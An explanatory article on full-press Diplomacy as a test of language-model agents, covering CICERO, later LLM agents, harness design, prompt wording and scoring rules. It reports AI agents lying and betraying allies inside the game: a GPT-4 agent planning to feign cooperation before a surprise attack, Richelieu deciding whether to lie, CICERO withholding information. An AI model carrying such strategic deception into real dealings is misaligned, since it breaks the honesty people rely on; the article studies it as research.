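# Full-press Diplomacy and other multi-party negotiation games as tests of language-model agents

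## The game of Diplomacy and how language models came to play it

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players bargain in private, promise each other whatever they like, and then move their pieces in secret. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and it went on sale in 1959. AI researchers have used it for decades as a test of negotiation, because even a player who calculates well won't get far without help from other players, who are free to refuse it.

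Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have played Diplomacy since 2022. Researchers study how the models form alliances, keep promises and betray allies, and try to work out whether good results come from skill at building coalitions or mostly from skill at moving pieces.

### The rules

Each player controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centers. Every center a power owns supports one unit, either an army or a fleet. The powers start with three centers each, except Russia, which has four, and the remaining twelve are neutral. A player who reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright, which players call a solo. Otherwise, the surviving players can agree to share a draw, or the game ends on a date set beforehand and the players count centers.

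Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and both begin with negotiation. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows half an hour before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. Players may say anything to anyone, and nothing they say or sign is binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders at once. The game uses no dice, and chance only decides which country each player draws, so a plan that fails does so because of an order someone wrote.

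A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring province, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet at sea) convoy an army across the water. A unit with an illegal order or no order stays where it is. Centers change hands only after the Fall turn, when each power builds or removes units to match the number of centers it now owns.

Players call the talk "press". Full press means free, private, non-binding messages, as in the original game. No-press, or gunboat, allows only orders, and some groups play a middle version in which all talk must be public. Players can still cooperate in a no-press game by supporting a neighbor's army unasked and hoping that the neighbor understands the signal.

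### One attack on Munich

All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so an army can't push out another army without support. A second unit supports the first by giving up its own move to add one to the first unit's strength, which it can do only if it could have moved to the target province itself. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and much of the bargaining in Diplomacy is about this support.

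Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Munich, where a single German army stands. England has an army next door in Ruhr and has promised to help. In the game's notation the orders are:

- France: A Bur–Mun
- England: A Ruh S A Bur–Mun
- Germany: A Mun Holds

France attacks with strength 2 and Germany defends with strength 1, so the French army moves in and the German army must retreat or disband. If this happens in the Fall and the French army stays there, France gains control of Munich and can have one more unit, while Germany can have one fewer.

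If England instead writes "A Ruh Holds", France attacks with strength 1 against a defender of strength 1. Equal strengths produce a standoff, so nobody moves. France learns of England's choice only when the orders are revealed, and it has gained nothing while showing Germany where it meant to go. England could also have supported the German army, raising the defense to 2, because the rules let a player support any unit without its owner's consent.

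An attack can also fail without a broken promise. If a second German army moves from Kiel against Ruhr on the same turn, England's support fails even though England ordered it as promised. An attack on a supporting unit cuts its support, even if the attack fails, unless it comes from the province the support is directed against. The revealed orders show whether England broke its promise or had its support cut. Much of the game's appeal for measuring honesty is that a player's promises can be compared directly with their orders, with no dice involved. Lying is also an ordinary part of the game. In one of Renegade Game Studios' worked examples, Russia promises to leave Prussia but holds there, so two German units lined up to advance cannot move.

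### Why alliances form and why they end

As the Munich example shows, a power seldom gets far alone. Two French armies can beat one German army, but Germany can restore the standoff by supporting its army with another unit, and every unit France brings to one border is missing from another. When all the powers have roughly equal forces, a power usually breaks a standoff by getting another power's unit to support its attack.

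Neutral centers alone aren't enough for a solo victory. Even a power that began with three centers and took all twelve neutral ones would own only 15, three short of the 18 it needs. It would have to take the rest from other players' homelands.

Two allies can't both reach the 18 centers needed to win, because the board has only 34. If they divide the whole map evenly, they hold 17 each, and the next center either of them takes must come from the other. Players know this from the first turn. As Renegade Game Studios put it, "In order to win the game, a player must eventually stand alone." Allies who will settle for a draw can stay loyal to the end, so the amount of betrayal in a game depends partly on how much more a solo win is worth than a shared draw.

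### CICERO

Before 2022, most Diplomacy programs either played no-press or negotiated in a fixed code of proposals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), published in *Science*, introduced CICERO, an agent from Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) that played full press against people in ordinary English.

Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, had worked for chess and Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, where a program trained this way can settle into habits that only its own copies understand, and humans won't ally with it. An earlier program had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans, even without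 dialogue. So the FAIR team used 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net to keep CICERO's play close to that of humans. About 40,000 of those games included dialogue, totaling nearly 13 million messages.

CICERO's first task each turn is to predict the other players. A model trained on the human games estimates what a person would probably order, given the board and the conversation so far. This estimate is the "anchor". A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusts it on the assumption that players also want to do well. It treats each player as maximizing

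expected value − λ × (distance from the anchor)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and λ sets how much weight human habit gets against advantage. Each possible set of orders ends up with a probability proportional to its anchor probability times e^(value/λ).

Suppose that after a friendly exchange the anchor gives England an 80% chance of supporting France and a 20% chance of attacking it, and that attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England. With λ at 0.1, that advantage multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7, and the forecast shifts to roughly 60 to 40. With λ at 0.05, an attack becomes the likelier outcome, at about 65%. CICERO handles lies in the same way. It updates its forecast based on a power's messages, then discounts them according to how much that power would gain by not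 doing what it said, without ever labeling a message honest or deceptive.

CICERO then plans its own orders by looking for those that do best against the predicted moves, with a small bonus for orders that fit the conversation. It uses a much smaller λ here than when it predicts other players' moves, so the conversation affects its own orders less than it affects those predictions.

CICERO plans its moves before it writes a message. Its language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), then receives an "intent", which consists of the orders CICERO plans for itself and the orders it would like the recipient to give. CICERO chooses the recipient's orders by considering only moves the recipient might plausibly make and picking the one that helps CICERO most. If the intent has CICERO entering Bulgaria with a partner's help, the model might write a polite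 request for support into Bulgaria. To train the model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the orders they implied. Because human players lie, the researchers dropped the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive before training the labeling model, according to FAIR's *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

The intents seem to have improved CICERO's messages. Expert players rated messages written for 126 game situations, before any filtering. They judged 93% of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan and 37% high quality, compared with 76% and 21% for a version that saw only the dialogue.

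The last stage filters the messages. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense and contradictions. A second filter removes messages that don't match the intent, and a third estimates whether sending a message would hurt CICERO's prospects, for example by telling a neighbor about an attack. In tournament play, the nonsense classifiers alone rejected 53% of what the model wrote.

CICERO replans each time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest". It is honest in that the model writes from the orders CICERO means to give at that moment, but a later message can change those orders, and the filter may hold back information that would hurt CICERO if revealed.

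One position shows the parts working together. CICERO, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England and has proposed to call it off:

- If England agrees and asks CICERO to pull its fleet back, CICERO puts the chance of an English withdrawal at 85%, pulls back as agreed and starts moving its armies off the coast.
- If England answers that it can't trust CICERO, the forecast becomes a 90% chance of attack. CICERO's armies stay where they are and its fleet attacks Edinburgh.
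- If England offers peace on condition that CICERO also vacates Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because giving up both provinces would leave it too exposed.

### The 2022 result

FAIR entered CICERO anonymously in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. The games stopped after the game year 1908, and the players then split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each held. An even share would be 14.3%. CICERO averaged 25.8%, a little over twice its opponents' average of 12.4%.

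Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who had played five or more, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league.

This was a strong result under particular conditions. Negotiation lasted five minutes a turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the hurry helped CICERO's mistakes pass for human ones. Nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI, though the site warns in general terms that it takes part in AI research. Only one player voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts, and did so after a game. Although CICERO was built to make allies, it considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and had no model of how a conversation might affect a relationship over the course of a game. Its score also reflects its planning and dialogue combined. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues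 (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later attributed most of CICERO's success to its tactics.

### After CICERO

CICERO needed a large archive of human games and a planner built specifically for Diplomacy. Researchers later tried to do without one or the other.

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built around a general language model without any human game data. Each turn, the model sorts the other powers into likely friends and enemies and infers what they want. It then sets a short-term goal and revises it using similar positions from its memory. During negotiation, it assesses whether the other player is lying and whether to lie in return. The memory is built through self-play, with copies of the agent playing all seven powers.

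Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu outperformed CICERO. FAIR's worry was that agents trained through self-play fail with human partners, and a win over another program doesn't show whether Richelieu has this problem. A language model trained on human writing may be less prone to it.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, left out negotiation and fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on no-press games. A player can face from 10^21 to 10^64 combinations of orders in a turn, so DipLLM chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. An older Diplomacy program supplied the training examples, and piKL estimated which orders were good. In a pool of five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% to CICERO's 20.8% with about 1.5% as much training data, a figure the researchers estimated from the computing hardware involved. Neither program used its search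 procedure in that comparison. In a separate test, DipLLM won more than an even share of games against six copies of CICERO with search switched on.

In the same experiments, a language model that had no fine-tuning and had to choose all its orders in a single step scored only 0.2% against six copies of the older program. Choosing orders unit by unit raised the score to 9.9%, and adding the fine-tuning raised it to 29.4%.

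Unmodified models were already playing by then, at least against copies of themselves. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with only prompting played the standard game, and in one game England planned to "play along with Germany for now" while it prepared a surprise attack. Only the strongest models seemed worth trying until 2025, when *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues) released software that lets general-purpose models, including fairly small ones, play all seven seats in a full-press game with no Diplomacy training.

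## How a language model is connected to the board

A language model takes in text and produces text, so to play Diplomacy it needs a second program that describes the board in words, carries messages between the players and turns the model's answers into orders. Researchers call this program a harness.

Duffy and colleagues built their harness around an existing Diplomacy engine, which checks the orders against the rules and works out the result. CICERO had a separate planner to choose its moves, but here the language model chooses them itself, based on what the harness shows it. A poor description of the board can therefore make a capable model play badly.

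*How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), Duffy's account of the AI Diplomacy project for the technology newsletter Every, describes a first version that gave the models complete tables of every territory, unit and possible move. The tables grew longer each turn. Games froze in the middle of a move, and the models acted more or less at random and often broke the rules. Samuel Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether Duffy himself could play from the tables. Duffy couldn't, and the team replaced them with plain-text summaries of who held what, which territories connected and which moves mattered.

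### What the model sees of the board

Each turn, the harness gives a model the name of its country, the current game date and the year the game will end. It then lists the position of every unit, the centers each power holds and the orders from earlier turns. It also describes the surroundings of each of the model's own units.

Duffy and colleagues print the block for Russia's fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, in what looks like the opening position. Put into ordinary English, it gives the model this information:

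- Sevastopol is a coastal province with a supply center. You hold it, and your fleet is there.
- The neighboring provinces are Armenia, the Black Sea and Rumania.
- The nearest foreign units are all Turkish: a fleet in Ankara, by way of Armenia; an army in Constantinople, by way of the Black Sea; and an army in Smyrna, one step beyond Constantinople.
- The nearest supply centers you don't control are Ankara and Constantinople, which are Turkish, and Bulgaria, which nobody owns. Each comes with a route.
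- Your fleet can move to Armenia, and either the Turkish fleet in Ankara or the Turkish army in Smyrna could support it. It can move to Rumania, perhaps with support from the Austrian army in Budapest, or to the Black Sea, perhaps with support from the fleet in Ankara. It can also hold, and your own army in Moscow could support it there.

The harness finds the routes by searching for the shortest path through the places that type of unit can enter. Moscow and Ukraine also border Sevastopol, but a fleet can't enter either one, so the block leaves them out.

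This spares the model work that has been difficult for language models. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of planning and negotiation games for language models, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 with questions about Diplomacy positions. Nearly all could report where units stood and which provinces were adjacent, but they did much worse when asked which territories a power could attack and how many supporting units it would need.

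The printed text has some gaps and an error, however. Rumania is a neutral supply center one move from Sevastopol, but the block doesn't mark it as a center, and the list of nearest centers starts with Ankara, two moves away. The Austrian army in Budapest could reach Sevastopol in two moves through Rumania, but it isn't listed among the nearest foreign units, presumably because the search only follows routes open to the fleet. A second example, for an Italian army in Venice, shows Tyrolia as an unclaimed supply center, though it isn't a supply center.

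If the models received text like this during games, errors in the description may have caused some moves that look like bad judgment. A model that knew the map from its training data could ignore the errors, so the harness may partly reward prior knowledge of Diplomacy.

### Messages and memory

After the models receive the board state, they negotiate. The benchmark games had three rounds of messages before each set of moves. In each round, all the models wrote at the same time, either privately to particular players or to everyone. In the public version of the game, each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, according to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*.

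Everyone writes at once, so players can't reply to a message until the next round. If France asks England in round one to support an attack on Munich, England can agree in round two, which leaves them one round to settle anything else. CICERO, by contrast, could reply at any point in the negotiation.

Between rounds, each model writes a private summary of the negotiations that records what the players agreed, what the model intends to do this turn and its wider goals. The model also labels every other power as Ally, Friendly, Neutral, Unfriendly or Enemy. The harness includes the goals and labels in later prompts, along with recent entries from the model's private diary.

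The appendix doesn't make clear whether a model can still see the actual messages when it writes its orders. According to the summary instructions, the full negotiation log won't be available at that stage, so the summary must include everything important. But the template that supplies information for writing orders has a space for the current round's messages. Several prompts share this template, so the space may be empty when the model writes orders. The version that Duffy and colleagues published in 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, omits the appendix and doesn't resolve the question.

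How a model keeps track of earlier messages would affect how researchers interpret a broken promise. Suppose England agrees in round two to support a French move into Munich, and in round three the two countries change the target to Belgium. If England's summary keeps only the first agreement, England will support a move that France no longer makes. Anyone comparing the messages with the orders would count a broken commitment, although the model had only followed its incomplete summary.

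### From an answer to an order

When negotiation ends, the harness prompts the model for orders. The prompt sets a single objective: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." It instructs the model to take a province by sending exactly one unit there and using the others to support it. It also lists the legal moves for each of the model's units.

The list includes orders to support the model's own units but not those of other powers. The prompt includes a note about this omission, and the model has to work out the missing orders by checking which foreign units are near its own. But the Sevastopol block does list foreign units that could support the Russian fleet. The harness therefore makes it easier to ask for help than to give it. A model that rarely supports its allies may be playing selfishly, or it may have trouble writing orders that aren't on the list.

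The model first reasons in free text and then gives its orders in JSON, a simple format that other software can read. An order looks like "F SEV - RUM", meaning that the fleet in Sevastopol moves to Rumania. The model has to write the orders for all its units in one answer. In their no-press experiments with DipLLM, Xu and colleagues found that an untrained model did much better when it chose orders one unit at a time.

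If a model takes longer than 30 seconds, garbles its answer or gives an illegal order, the harness tries again. If the problem persists, the harness orders a hold. If the failure happens during negotiation, the model sends no message.

This keeps the game moving, but it can obscure why a unit held. The model may have chosen to defend, written an illegal order or run out of time. If England's army in Ruhr held in the Munich example, France couldn't tell from the revealed orders whether England had lied or misspelled the name of a province. The time limit could especially hurt models that reason at length before answering.

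### How much the wording matters

In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, depending on the model. The models dated from mid-2025, several generations behind those of late 2026, so current models may make fewer of the mistakes described here.

Errors at this rate add up because an attack usually needs more than one order. If mistakes are independent and equally common in moves and supports, a two-unit attack gets both orders accepted between 74% and 88% of the time without retries. The real figure for the weaker models is probably lower, since they had particular trouble with support orders. Most models also gave more invalid orders per turn as they gained units, which handicaps any model that starts winning. OpenAI's o3 showed almost no increase.

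To find out which parts of the prompt helped, Duffy and colleagues gave all seven seats to Devstral-Small, a fairly small open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, and replayed one turn many times with different prompts. Three changes clearly increased the share of orders that succeeded:

- The first was to repeat the list of possible moves. The original prompt already contained them, scattered among the information about each unit, but a short list at the end still helped.
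- The second was to explain how support works and give 12 worked examples. Oddly, this did little for support orders, and most of the improvement came in ordinary moves.
- The third was to leave out the history of earlier orders. Models tended to repeat what they saw there.

Combining all three changes worked best. In general, orders succeeded less often as the prompt got longer. But the third change, removing past orders, may hurt the model in a full game, because past orders are a player's best evidence of who kept their word. Without them, a model has to rely on its diary and its labels to remember a betrayal.

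A valid order can still fail, because a move can end in a standoff and an attack can cut a support. The order success rate depends on what the other players do as well as on whether the model understands the rules.

The other main problem was passivity. For many models, especially the smaller ones, more than half of their orders were holds. Duffy and colleagues tried to change this with three successive versions of the prompt, each pushing harder for active play. The table shows the results for Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters.

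| Prompt | Main change | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Few instructions | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Ranks actions, with support for the model's own attacks ahead of support for allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Calls nearly every hold a wasted turn and encourages risks | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY", plus targets for captures and more examples of support | 24.1% |

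The slogan in the third version changed the model's behavior far more than the mild wording of the second version did, even though the slogan is false in Diplomacy, where a power under attack often has good reason to hold. By the end, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves, and its support orders succeeded more often.

The bolder play also seems to have won more games. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompts. With the third version, it won 9 of 10 and captured almost twice as many centers. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 50 such comparisons (Fisher exact test, p of about 0.02).

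That is fairly good evidence that the prompt mattered, but with ten games on each side of the comparison, the size of the effect is uncertain. The opponents were mostly small models that also often ordered their units to hold. An all-out attack may be much less effective against players who defend properly or ally against an aggressor.

### Replaying a single turn

The tests of prompt wording used a method that Duffy and colleagues call Critical State Analysis. They save a game at an interesting moment, change one thing, such as a paragraph of the prompt, and replay that phase 30 to 120 times. Language models' answers usually vary between runs, so the replays give a range of results. They then compare that range with the one from the unchanged prompt.

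The main advantage of replaying a phase is that it uses about one-eightieth of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) needed to play the same number of full games up to 1930. Every replay also starts from the same position. In full games, one lucky capture in the second year can change the rest of the game, so it can take many games to distinguish the effect of a new prompt from chance.

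The method works well for questions that take only one turn to answer, such as whether a model writes legal orders. Duffy and colleagues also used it in their study of persuasion, in which Turkey had one negotiation phase to win over six hostile powers.

The replays can't show how the game would have ended. If a new prompt gets Russia's fleet into Rumania more often, Austria might respond by attacking Rumania the next year, or Turkey might take advantage of Sevastopol being empty, but the replays stop before either could happen. A prompt that improves one turn could still lose games, so the ten-game comparison with Devstral-Small adds information that the replays can't provide.

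The results also depend on which moment is replayed. A prompt that helps a power with 12 units and many orders to write may make little difference in the opening, when it has only three units. A saved game also includes diary entries and labels that the model wrote under the old prompt. A replay tests the new prompt with that history, whereas in a full game the new prompt would have shaped the history from the start.

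### When instructions look like character

When language models play Diplomacy, part of what looks like personality may come from the harness. People who watch the games often describe the models as if they had personalities. Duffy and colleagues, for example, call Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 aggressive and Gemini 2.5 Flash diplomatic.

The benchmark uses the baseline prompts to show how models behave without much guidance. But even the standard prompt makes "world domination" the goal, includes "Expand aggressively" among its tips, and discourages passive holds. The order prompt rules out any result short of 18 centers, though the ordinary rules allow the survivors to agree to a draw. When a model summarizes a negotiation, it must list the moves it has agreed to and state whether it intends to carry them out. This gives researchers useful information, but it also reminds the model every turn that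 it could break its word.

This advice is reasonable in a game that players win by conquest, and a human beginner might get similar advice from a friend. But it makes it hard to tell from aggressive play whether the model is aggressive by nature.

Every model in the benchmark received the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the differences between models. If Kimi-K2 threatens its neighbors more than Gemini does, though, the two may differ mainly in how they respond to that particular wording. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), Duffy writes that a more aggressive prompt turned OpenAI's GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played well without special prompting. This is his impression of their play, and he gives no figures. If he is right, a ranking of the two could change with the prompt, and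 anyone who saw GPT-5 under only one prompt would misjudge its character.

The relationship labels raise a similar problem because they are used as data but also go back into the prompts. Duffy and colleagues treat the labels a model receives from other powers as a sign of its diplomatic skill. But a power that has called Turkey an enemy sees that label the next time it negotiates, and it may repeat the label partly because it is already in the prompt, just as the models tended to repeat their old orders. An early misunderstanding could then look like lasting hostility.

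### How other harnesses differ

Yao and colleagues use the same Diplomacy engine for *SPIN-Bench*. Their harness gives the model the state of the board, the relevant history, a list of legal actions and any messages. Across the benchmark's games, a model that proposes an illegal move gets up to ten retries and loses automatically if they all fail. Duffy and colleagues' harness would instead order the unit to hold and continue the game. A model that occasionally fails to correct an illegal move could therefore finish with a respectable result in Duffy and colleagues' harness but forfeit in *SPIN-Bench*.

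Yao and colleagues check that a model has basic skills before letting it play the full game. The model plays France with no negotiation, while the other six powers neither move nor build and disband units only when they have to. A model that can't capture centers under these conditions has a problem with the board or the rules, so there is little point in studying its diplomacy.

In their main experiments, between two and five models share the seven countries, instead of each country having its own player. In the version with four, for example, the model being tested plays Russia, and three other models control two countries each. One model controls both Austria and England, so the two countries can cooperate without having to trust each other. This removes much of the difficulty of building an alliance for the models with two countries, while Russia faces three ready-made partnerships.

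Yao and colleagues played each line-up once with negotiation and once without it. OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 centers without negotiation and 10 with it, and o1-preview fell from 15 to 11. DeepSeek-R1 had 16 both times, and GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17. They suggest that negotiation interferes with the planning of otherwise strong models.

That is possible, but one game of each kind is thin evidence. A simpler explanation is that once the players can talk, the weaker ones can organize against whoever is ahead. o1's orders also didn't get worse in every respect, since its share of successful attacks rose from 44% to 83% with negotiation, even though it ended up with fewer centers.

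In the same games, these older models seem to have rarely managed to help each other. Yao and colleagues counted how often a model's support for another power's attack succeeded. Without negotiation, the rate was zero for every model listed except GPT-4o, at 25%. With negotiation, it rose to 40% for GPT-4o and 67% for DeepSeek-R1 but stayed at zero for o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It makes sense that negotiation would help, because a support order only works if the other power makes the expected move, and players who can't talk have to guess. But such round figures probably come from only a few attempts.

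Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled 1,864 messages from games with six agents. By its count, other players accepted about 67% of o1's proposals and 37% of GPT-4o's. It also rated o1 as far more peaceful than the others. Being agreeable evidently didn't guarantee a good result, since o1 lost the most ground when negotiation was allowed.

Some researchers use a language model only to talk to other players. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), the prompt contains the current phase, the latest orders, a short list of units and centers, and the conversation between two players. The model's task is to persuade the other player to make moves that help its own position. This setup is useful for studying how a model argues its case, but a conversation with one partner leaves out what the model told everyone else. In a full game, a player often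 has to keep promises to several countries consistent.

Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online league that was running in 2026, has people compete by writing prompts for Anthropic's Claude, which plays every seat that isn't taken by a simple scripted player. Before each set of moves, a player can send one public message and a private letter to each of the other six. The model receives the whole board, a table of who owns each center, two years of history, the messages sent to it and its private notes. Differences between entrants' results come from their prompts, along with luck and the countries they draw, whereas Duffy and colleagues mostly keep the prompt fixed and vary the model to learn about models.

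Cogplomacy also lets players attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to stay out of a province or support a unit. The software compares these pledges with the players' orders and records a broken one as a "stab", so nobody has to decide what a vague sentence committed a player to. It can't check promises made only in ordinary prose this way, and a careful liar could leave the pledge out.

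## How a seven-player game is turned into a score

A player wins Diplomacy only by reaching 18 supply centers, but games between competent players usually stop before anyone does. Comparing the players then requires another rule for unfinished games, and that rule decides most of the ranking. Tournament organizers have never agreed on one. The World Diplomacy Database lists systems going back to 1976, based on draws, center counts, finishing order or a mixture of these. Researchers who test language models face the same choice.

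### Why most games have no winner

Everyone can see when one power pulls ahead, and all the others lose if it reaches 18 supply centers, so they have a reason to drop their quarrels and block it. Blocking is easier because the map has stalemate lines, which are chains of provinces that a few cooperating players can hold forever against any attack.

Time is the other obstacle. The blog guide *How to Play Diplomacy* (2018) says the "vast majority" of tournament games end in draws because players run out of time. Under NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the rules for that year's world championship, players get 15 minutes for each negotiation up to 1903, 12 minutes up to 1907 and 10 minutes after that, plus two minutes each time to write orders. A game that lasted until 1925 would take almost eleven hours, not counting the time needed to work out the results. From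 Spring 1906, the surviving players can vote unanimously to end the game.

Duffy and colleagues end their benchmark games at game year 1925, partly because every turn costs money, and CICERO's league games ended after 1908. Some games end in a solo victory when the opposition is weak. Devstral-Small, for example, won nine of ten games with an aggressive prompt. For games that end without a solo, researchers need a way to score the unfinished position.

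### Six scores for one board

Suppose a game stops at the end of 1925 with three of the seven powers eliminated and the other four holding 12, 12, 6 and 4 centers. In the formulas below, c is the number of centers a power holds and n is the number of surviving powers.

- Solo only: 1 for a player with at least 18 centers and 0 for everyone else.
- Draw-size scoring: 1/n for each survivor and 0 for the rest. A solo takes the whole point. The blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020) gives this as the basic model for systems that recognize only wins, draws and losses.
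- Sum of squares: c² divided by the sum of all seven players' squared center counts. A solo again takes everything. CICERO's league used this rule.
- Raw center count: c, or c/34 as a share of the board. The website webDiplomacy used to award points per center but has abandoned the system, according to its forum thread *Scoring systems and what they mean*.
- World DipCon 2025: 10c + 60/n for each survivor, and another 2c for a player who leads outright. A solo earns 400 points, and a player who is knocked out gets one point for each year played.
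- Game score, from Duffy and colleagues: Y_alive + SC + (Y_max − Y_win), where only a winner gets the part in brackets. Y_alive is the year of elimination or the final year of the game, whichever comes first. SC is the center count in that year, Y_max is the final year and Y_win is the year of the win.

Duffy and colleagues don't state which year their formula counts from. Their published averages run from 29.4 to 41.2, too low for full calendar years, so they apparently count from 1900, which makes 1925 worth 25 points. Counting from 1901 would fit almost as well and would lower every score by one point. The figures here count from 1900.

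| Rule | Each 12-center power | 6-center power | 4-center power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sum of squares | 42.4% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Raw center count | 35.3% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| World DipCon 2025 | 135 | 75 | 55 |
| Game score | 37 | 31 | 29 |

The power with four centers gets the same score as the leaders under draw-size scoring and a ninth of their score under sum of squares. Under the game score, it gets 29 and they get 37, a fairly small gap given that it has a third as many centers.

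### What each rule rewards

Draw-size scoring rewards players for eliminating small neighbors. If the two leaders eliminate the four-center power, each survivor's share rises from 25% to 33.3%, no matter who takes its centers. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* describes players "sharpening" a draw by removing anyone who isn't needed for it. The two leaders gain nothing by fighting each other unless one of them can win outright.

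Some players think the rule also makes people timid. JECE (2022), in *Moderate scoring systems*, a thread on webDiplomacy's forum, complains that when a winner takes everything, players have so much to lose that they set up a stalemate line instead of trying to win. One remedy, the *Proposed DipCon Scoring System* published in the hobby magazine *Diplomacy World*, would penalize a large power that settles for a draw by subtracting from its points its lead over the smallest member of the draw. On the board above, the leaders would get 17 points each and the four-center power would get 25.

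Sum of squares encourages players to collect centers. A player with twice as many centers as another gets four times the score. A single late capture can also matter a lot. If two leaders are tied at 42.4% and one takes a center from the other on the last turn, its share rises to 49.4% and the other's drops to 35.4%. *Tournament Scoring* approves of the system because it produces clear results and lively games, but acknowledges that it exaggerates small gaps. One player in *Moderate scoring systems* found that powers with one or two centers had almost nothing to fight for, while strong powers fought over centers that brought them no closer to winning.

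Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player's share also depends on how the others divide the remaining centers. A power with 12 centers gets 46.8% if its rivals hold 8, 8 and 6, but only 31.4% if they hold 17 and 5. This rewards a player for keeping its rivals evenly matched, which takes negotiation. Raw center count and the game score give the same score for 12 centers in both cases.

The game score mostly rewards staying alive. Each year of survival is worth one point, the same as a center, so a model that lasts until 1925 gets 25 points for survival. Under the World DipCon rules, an eliminated player also gets a point for each year, but each center a survivor holds is worth ten. In the benchmark, the tested model always plays France, which begins with three centers. A model that held only those three until 1925 would score 28, about two-thirds of the best average in Duffy and colleagues' table.

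An early solo scores well. Winning in 1915 gives 53 points: 25 for the years, 18 for the centers and 10 for finishing ten years early. A solo in 1925 scores only 43, while a player who finishes one center short that year scores 42. Under the World DipCon rules, by contrast, a soloist would get 400 points, and a player who led with 17 centers against rivals with 10 and 7 would get 224.

These differences affect how much risk a player should take. Suppose that in 1920 one of the two leaders can either play safe and finish on the board above or betray its ally. The leader wins in 1922 with 18 centers if the betrayal works, and is eliminated by its neighbors in the same year if it fails. Most failed betrayals are less costly, but assuming elimination keeps the arithmetic simple. The last column shows how likely success must be for betrayal to be the right choice for a player who wants the highest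 average score.

| Rule | Play safe | Betrayal works | Betrayal fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo only | 0 | 1 | 0 | Any chance at all |
| Draw-size | 25% | 100% | 0 | 25% |
| World DipCon 2025 | 135 | 400 | 22 | 30% |
| Sum of squares | 42.4% | 100% | 0 | 42% |
| Game score | 37 | 46 | 22 | 63% |
| Raw center count | 12 | 18 | 0 | 67% |

A player with a 50% chance should attack under four of these scoring rules and keep the peace under the other two. An observer who knew only the moves could therefore conclude that two players differed in character when they were only playing under different scoring rules.

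### The goal in the prompt and the goal in the score

Human tournament players can read the scoring rules before a game and adapt their play, but none of the prompts printed with Duffy and colleagues' benchmark mentions the game score, so the models can't do the same. The order prompt makes 18 centers the only acceptable result, which amounts to solo-only scoring, but the researchers grade the models on a scale where survival and partial gains make up most of the points.

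Suppose the same leader with 12 centers has a 40% chance of succeeding in its betrayal. A model that follows its instructions should attack, since playing safe is certain to leave it short of 18 centers. The attack would earn 31.6 points on average, but a model that disregards the instruction and sits still gets 37, so the benchmark ranks it higher in this position.

The mismatch also affects what a model should do at the end of the game. The game information models receive for writing orders includes the final year, so they know when retaliation becomes impossible. In human tournaments, a known ending encourages players to grab territory late. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* gives a first-hand account of players colluding to take five or six centers on the last move. World DipCon's organizers keep the finishing time of the final round secret, which makes such a grab harder to plan. In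 the benchmark, a center captured in the last turn of 1925 adds a point, but a model told only about the 18-center goal has no reason to take it unless it would complete a solo.

There is still a good case for giving partial credit. A benchmark of 20 games per model distinguishes poorly between models if it counts only solos, because two models that never win would tie at zero even if one usually finished with 14 centers and the other with four. Duffy and colleagues designed the score to cover elimination, survival and victory in a single number, and it separates such models.

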